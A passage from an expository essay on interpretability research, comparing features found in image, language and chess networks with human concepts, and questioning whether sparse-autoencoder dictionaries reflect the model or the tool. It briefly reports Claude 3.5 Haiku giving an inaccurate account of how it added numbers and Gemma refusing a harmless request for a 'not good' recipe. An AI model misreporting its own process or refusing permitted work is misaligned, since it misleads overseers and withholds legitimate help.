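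Human and model dimensions with the same name could still differ. Human and VGG-16 similarities correlated at 0.55 overall, and the best-matched pair of dimensions at 0.80. Yet VGG-16's animal dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects, and its string dimension also covered things that are not like string. Mahner and colleagues had already tested the labels by mapping which parts of a photograph drove each dimension, generating images to maximise it, and altering colours, shapes and backgrounds. These tests mostly supported the labels, and only the comparison with people revealed the differences. Researchers who named features in CLIP and Claude from the examples that activated them most strongly risked missing similar differences.

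The team next removed one dimension at a time from the lists of numbers to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and VGG-16 chose the same object for different reasons. This is the most direct evidence that agreement in behaviour does not require the same features. However, the team removed only dimensions that the method had recovered, not anything from the network itself or from people's mental representations.

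Some of the gap may arise because the dot product counts every activation equally, whereas people may attend to some properties more than others. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear transformation of networks' activations to one set of human judgements, which substantially improved agreement with two other sets. Networks can therefore contain much of the information behind human judgements but weight it differently from people. They also found that a network's training data and objective affected how well it matched people much more than its size and architecture, which made almost no difference. Networks matched human judgements well for food and animals, but not for royal and sports-related objects.

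### Robins, penguins and the category of birds

The odd-one-out studies compare objects with one another, while an older line of psychology research measures how well an object fits a category. People agree that robins and penguins are birds, but consider robins more typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether language models reflect both judgements, using ratings from the 1970s for 1,049 items in 34 categories.

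They took each item's activations from more than 40 models and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well these groups agreed with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The average AMI at each model's best layer was about 0.55. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size.

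Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, matched human similarity judgements about as well as current language models did. The broad match is real, but simple statistics about which words occur together are enough to produce it, so it is weak evidence about the abstract features of a larger model.

To test typicality, the team ranked items by their cosine similarity to the name of their category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's. BERT's rank correlation with people was 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match, and most text-generating models scored below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best matched people's typicality rankings less well than the input embeddings did.

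Plain distance in these models therefore doesn't follow human typicality. A particular direction still might, because the lists of numbers for "robin" and "bird" also contain information about grammar, spelling and much else. The linear transformations that improved the match for image networks suggest that information about typicality can be present and still have little effect on overall similarity.

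Shani and colleagues go further and argue that language models compress meaning more efficiently than people do. Their score for a grouping *C* of the items *X* is

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\;\sum_{i \in c}\|\mathbf{e}_i - \bar{\mathbf{e}}_c\|^2$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. The second measures how far the items' embeddings **e**ᵢ lie from the centre of their group. A lower score is better, and the models' groups scored lower than the human categories. But k-means searches for groups with the least spread in the model's own space, which is the same spread that the score penalises. Human categories were therefore almost certain to score worse, so the result is weak evidence that people's concepts are less compact in their minds.

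Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the tests with the same ratings, using dictionary features instead of raw activations. They measured the overlap between two words' active features by intersection over union. The overlaps recovered human categories no better than the activations did, and their correlation with typicality was around zero for most categories. The overlaps followed the model's own similarities more closely than people's.

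A second experiment tested whether features add up as concepts do. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should remain active when "yellow" comes before it. Bolik and colleagues added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns and found that many of the noun's original features switched off. Autoencoders can pass this test in principle, since wide ones passed it on artificial data with known features. The noun's features may switch off because the dictionary contains narrower features for particular kinds of shovel, just as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet contained narrower features for San Francisco.

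The main results come from the smallest Gemma 3 model, which also did much worse than the largest one in Karne's Serbian test. More importantly for the strong hope, the overlap measure compares whole sets of features and ignores how strongly each one fires. A single feature for birds could fire more strongly for robins than for penguins with almost no effect on the overlap.

### Emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5

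Anthropic's study of emotions comes closer to single features. Goh and colleagues had found that CLIP's emotion neurons roughly recover the scales of pleasantness and intensity that psychologists use. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for the same structure in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. If **h̄**ₑ is the average activation over the stories for emotion *e*, its direction is

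$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{e'}$$

The researchers then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. They call the results emotion vectors.

These vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The prompts differ by a single digit, but the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers when the prompt described the overdose.

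The axis along which the emotion vectors varied most had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis had a correlation of 0.66 with their ratings of intensity. These correlations cover the 45 emotions that also appear in a study of people. The two axes account for 26% and 15% of the variation between the vectors, so the comparison with people leaves out the other 59%.

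Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the match with human judgements and expected that a simple embedding model might produce a similar one. Like the broad categories in Word2Vec, the match could come from the way people write about emotions. The method also starts from human words, so it always produces a direction for each word. The search for grammatical features with linguists' labels has the same limitation.

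An experiment on Sonnet's preferences gives stronger evidence because it tests causation. Sonnet chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Its choices were used to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read half of the activities raised their scores by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of this effect closely followed each vector's original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

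Simple word statistics could explain the pleasantness axis, but not these changes in the model's choices. The directions evidently affect behaviour roughly as their names suggest, although the added vectors were large, at half the typical size of the model's activations.

In other respects the vectors do not behave like a person's emotions. They follow the emotion relevant to the current phrase and keep no lasting record of how any one character feels. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to find such a record, and it did well on most of the test dialogues. In ordinary documents, however, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. In *how emotions affect llms*, Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological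 brains.

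## Features that match no familiar human concept, and features that depend on the tool

The studies of emotions and grammar started from human words, so they could find only features that people already had names for. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they first used attribution graphs to trace the features behind an answer and only then tried to describe them. Some of these features help produce the answer in ways that few people would think to name.

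### Two paths to 95

The prompt was *calc: 36+59=*, which Haiku completes with 95. To find out what each feature does, the team gave the model 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted on a grid how active the feature was at the equals sign. A feature for sums of about 92 would appear as a diagonal band, and a feature for a particular last digit as a regular pattern.

Haiku splits the problem into two paths. On the first, which handles rough size, a feature for adding a number near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature leads to one for sums near 92. On the second, which handles the last digit, features for numbers ending in 9 lead to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feature activates one for sums ending in 5.

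The answer requires both paths. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only has to be less than five away from the right one. Here the estimate is 92, which is three away from 95 and seven away from 85.

Most people also know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, so the last-digit path is partly familiar. The rough path is less familiar, because it replaces the carrying that children learn at school. Yet when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as the graph for the sum alone.

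Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Asking a model what its features do is therefore an unreliable way to label them.

### The same feature in star tables and journal citations

The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 also fires on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. The latest measurement had started at minute 6, and the feature fired where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45.

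Another example was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36, or 1995. In the graph for this citation, the researchers recognised five features they had already seen in plain sums. These combined with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model uses the feature to add.

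The model can also use the result of an addition as a step in a longer calculation. Haiku correctly completes *assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==* with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering "9", but when a multiplication follows, they also activate features that use the 9 to reach 27.

The feature for 6 and 9 does well on invariance and causal use. Its specificity is less certain because the team found that the examples it inspected "often" gave a reason to expect a number ending in 5, but didn't count the exceptions. Its human correspondence depends on what the match is supposed to show. People can understand "adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9", but they wouldn't normally put a star table and a bibliography in the same category because of it. Like the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, the feature is easy to describe but isn't a familiar concept. It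 supports the weak hope, that people can understand a network's features, but not the strong one.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters did not use

Haiku learned from text that included many sums done by people, whereas AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. It became far stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

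AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that it corresponded to a direction **v** in one layer of the network. If **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and the worse line, the search was for

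$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

The first part favours directions that involve few neurons. The second requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as printed, so the actual calculation presumably requires a positive difference.

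This produced many directions, which the researchers filtered in two steps. They first tested whether each direction was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested for novelty, using the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857. A concept counted as new if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. About 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

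A concept that passes the novelty filter is unusual in human games as AlphaZero represents them, but a player might still know the idea and rarely get to use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a study. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

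| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published table lists the last score as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point improvement printed beside it fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in the team's earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Overall, the share of puzzles solved rose from 25% to 46%.

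Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with these results, all in whole puzzles, the usual standard error across concepts can't be much below 0.3. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the reported error implies.

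It is also unclear what the players learned. Copies of the student network trained on a concept improved more than copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to consider stranger moves, although the researchers think that players at this level already do so. But the scores may understate the learning, because in the last stage the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

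One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on puzzles for a concept that combines better piece placement with restricting the opponent. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's defences enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

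Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. Schut and colleagues say the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them and in how little weight it gives to rules of thumb such as keeping the king safe. They also warn that their verbal descriptions of the concepts may leave much out. These features are therefore less alien than a wholly new idea, but they are harder to put into words than Haiku's addition features, and the players had to learn them from examples.

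A grandmaster did not learn another concept, playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but overlooked some of the reasons for it, and then rejected the right move in a later puzzle.

There is less evidence that AlphaZero itself relies on these directions. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues strengthened directions for known strategic themes inside the network, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes. This supports the general method, but the themes came from a human collection of puzzles, so the experiment did not test the newly discovered concepts.

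### Whether machine concepts need new words

If networks have concepts that people lack, familiar labels could mislead researchers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent new words for such concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, even where they appear to agree. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript *M* for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates weakly on other landmarks, which shows why such a reminder could be useful.

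A good new word also needs the right level of detail. A word for the exact state of every neuron would never apply twice, and a word as general as "thing" would convey almost no information. Another advantage of words is that people can combine them, as in "a short answer that is good in the machine's sense".

The authors concede that ordinary language may already be able to describe any concept, given enough words. But they argue that long descriptions are hard to use, and that people could not easily talk about houseboats if they had to define "house" each time. Ordinary language works fairly well for Haiku's addition features, since a short phrase covers each of them. The chess concepts are a better case for new words, because even the researchers who found them struggled to describe them.

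Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once machines surpass people, and cite the superhuman play of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind Go program. This answers a second objection, that larger models will come to share human concepts without special effort. But the gap need not widen in every subject, because a model could surpass people by calculating better with the same concepts. The AlphaZero team acknowledged that computing power is one source of superhuman ability.

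To show how a new word might work, the researchers added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. They trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, using pairs of better and worse responses. The new word made Gemma vary its answers. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model mostly said 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses had only about a 20% expected chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt raised Gemma's chance sharply.

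That word teaches a machine a human concept, but another was meant to capture Gemma's own concept of a good response. Gemma gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for extremely "good" ones in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for extremely "not good" ones. When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which fits its habit of scoring refusals low. The word therefore had some of the intended effect, but the researchers did not compare it with the ordinary English word "good", so the result is weak evidence that Gemma's concept of quality needs its own word.

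A model may be able to help define such words. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes using questionnaires to have a model describe the kind of response a new word names. For a word trained to produce incorrect answers, the model described such answers as incorrect, though some questions produced no useful description of some words. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's descriptions. In this case, however, researchers could check the description against the training examples they had chosen, which they could not do for a feature whose meaning was unknown.

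### Same data, different dictionaries

All this assumes that the features belong to the model. But the chess concepts came from a search with its own constraints, and most of the language-model features came from learned dictionaries. A strange feature in a dictionary may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this directly. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, with the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting values differed. The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each feature in the first with one in the second to make the total similarity as high as possible. If **d**ⱼ and **d**′ⱼ are the directions in the two dictionaries, it finds the pairing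 π that maximises

$$\sum_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_j, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

They paired the features twice, once by the directions that features read and once by the directions that features write. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

By this standard, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The models also differ, but among dictionaries for the same Pythia model, larger ones overlapped less too. Longer training raised the overlap, while allowing more features to be active at once lowered it. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

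Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it predicted its activity well, yet the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. An interpretable feature can therefore be missing from a dictionary that differs only in its random initialization. On average, shared features were easier to describe, and the features that fired most often tended to appear in every dictionary.

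Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a version that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. The older version, with a ReLU and a penalty on activity, was more stable, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of this type had found that over 90% of features matched. Templeton and colleagues used the older version for Claude 3 Sonnet, but their dictionaries were up to 250 times the size of Paulo and Belrose's largest. Training a second dictionary from another random start would show whether, for example, the eleven San Francisco features appear again in the same form.

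Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the usual measure of a dictionary's quality barely reflects how much its features change with the amount of training data. They compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but just 2% of the features matched strictly. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

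They also prove that dictionaries trained on smaller and larger samples of the same activations will eventually agree if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. Neither condition is guaranteed. Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement between dictionaries to a failure of the second condition, because the loss has many local optima where training can stop.

The disagreement may matter less than one would think from the percentages. Ghosh and colleagues summarise work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These features also cluster in small regions of the activation space that recur from one dictionary to another. Two dictionaries may thus have features in the same plane but along different axes, as in the example of the rotated food and drink dimensions. The plane would then be part of the model, while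 the choice of axes would come from the tool.

Even the angles between features depend on the autoencoder's design. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) compared designs on the activations of Pythia 160M. Designs with tighter constraints on the encoder produced less overlap between the directions of features that fire together. Researchers who interpret the distance between two features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz, therefore need to check that it holds under other designs.

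Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. This fits the results well, but it doesn't mean that every feature is arbitrary, since changing Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 altered the predicted date in a specific way. A successful intervention shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the model treats it as one unit. Results from single neurons in CLIP and Llama don't depend on a learned dictionary, but a neuron may still be the wrong unit to study.

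### What an untrained network can show

Another check is to apply a method to an untrained network, whose weights are random. If the method finds equally convincing explanations there, it may be measuring something other than learning. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues tested feature attributions, which show which parts of an input influenced a network's answer. Neither people nor numerical measures could distinguish the attributions of a trained network from those of an untrained one.

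Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the attributions may really be the same, or that the measures may be unable to capture the machine's concepts. The first explanation is simpler, and the second would be hard to disprove, since any failed control could count as evidence of a concept beyond human understanding.

The same concern applies to dictionaries. A transformer with random weights still receives a different list of numbers for each token, and some of that difference survives from layer to layer. A dictionary could therefore contain a feature that fires only on the word "coffee" and looks meaningful, although the model has learned nothing about coffee. That feature would not be expected to fire on the Finnish word *kahvi* too. Random weights are thus a much less plausible explanation for a feature that fires across languages, or on both a sum and a journal citation, than for one whose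 examples all contain the same word.

As a control, Merullo and colleagues connected an image encoder with random weights to GPT-J. Studies of shared features would be stronger if researchers routinely ran the same dictionary method and test on an untrained copy of the model.

### One dictionary for four language models

Although two dictionaries for one model can disagree, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a single dictionary for four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families.

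The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first cut each text into stretches that all four tokenizers could match. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the features are common to all. If **a**ₘ is the list of feature activations that model *m*'s encoder produces for a stretch of text, the method selects

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_{m=1}^{4} \frac{\mathbf{a}_m}{\|\mathbf{a}_m\|}\right)$$

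which is the set of features with the highest combined activation. Dividing by the length of each list prevents the model with the largest numbers from deciding everything. Half the time during training, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone, so that the finished dictionary also works with a single model. Each model's feature activations also have to reconstruct the other three models' activations, after an adjustment for scale.

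Separate dictionaries explained 83.1% of the variance in the models' activations on average, while the shared dictionary explained 80.3% when each model selected its own features. All four models used most of the features about equally often. For a typical feature, the correlation between models' activations on the same text was 1.8 times as high as when the researchers trained separate dictionaries and matched their features afterwards. The researchers could also add a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it, without changing the features or their descriptions.

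This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose. If many dictionaries describe a model about equally well, training can find one that also suits three other models, and here doing so reduced the explained variance by only a few percent. The low overlap between separate dictionaries therefore makes the models look more different than they are. But the method rewards agreement, so training produces some of it. Ognev and colleagues claim only that a common dictionary can be learned for the models they tested.

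The features were not trained to have the same meaning in every model, so it is more informative that their descriptions transfer. Descriptions shared across models did about as well as those for separate dictionaries, but the comparison covered only features whose descriptions had already passed a test of clarity. A feature for a frequent word would also pass easily, because all four models were given the same text.

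### A shared world or shared text

The common dictionary fits the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, different models are converging on a shared representation of the world. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same things, so models that learn well from either might represent those things in similar ways.

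Ognev and colleagues state the hypothesis more cautiously, as a claim about models trained on similar data. They cite Koepke and colleagues (2026) to show that the extent of the convergence is contested, and they treat the hypothesis as one possible explanation of their own results.

Models trained on "similar data" may instead resemble one another because they have all learned human descriptions, whatever the world behind those descriptions is like. People wrote the text that language models learn from, as well as the captions and category labels for many image models. The four models that share a dictionary all learned from human text, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

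AlphaZero is a better test because it never saw a human game and was not rewarded for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from its activations. A method that did not start from human labels also found several factors that people could interpret. A network can therefore develop some human concepts without human data.

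In the preprint on teaching grandmasters, Schut and colleagues tested directions for known concepts on new chess positions. In one late layer, the directions for pieces met the required conditions 99% of the time, compared with 76% for more complex concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. People and AlphaZero play by the same rules, and winning depends on material and threats to the king for both. Outside games, networks and people seldom do exactly the same task, and people's categories also reflect what they eat, fear and use.

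Evidence from image models suggests a larger role for human data. Image encoders trained with captions or labels worked much better with GPT-J than BEIT, which was trained without either. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training data and objectives had the most effect on how well models matched human judgements. Neither result rules out convergence on the structure of the world, since labels also carry information about it. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on recordings that people had not selected, captioned or labelled, and comparing their features with those of a language model. If the features still converged, shared human text could not be the whole reason.
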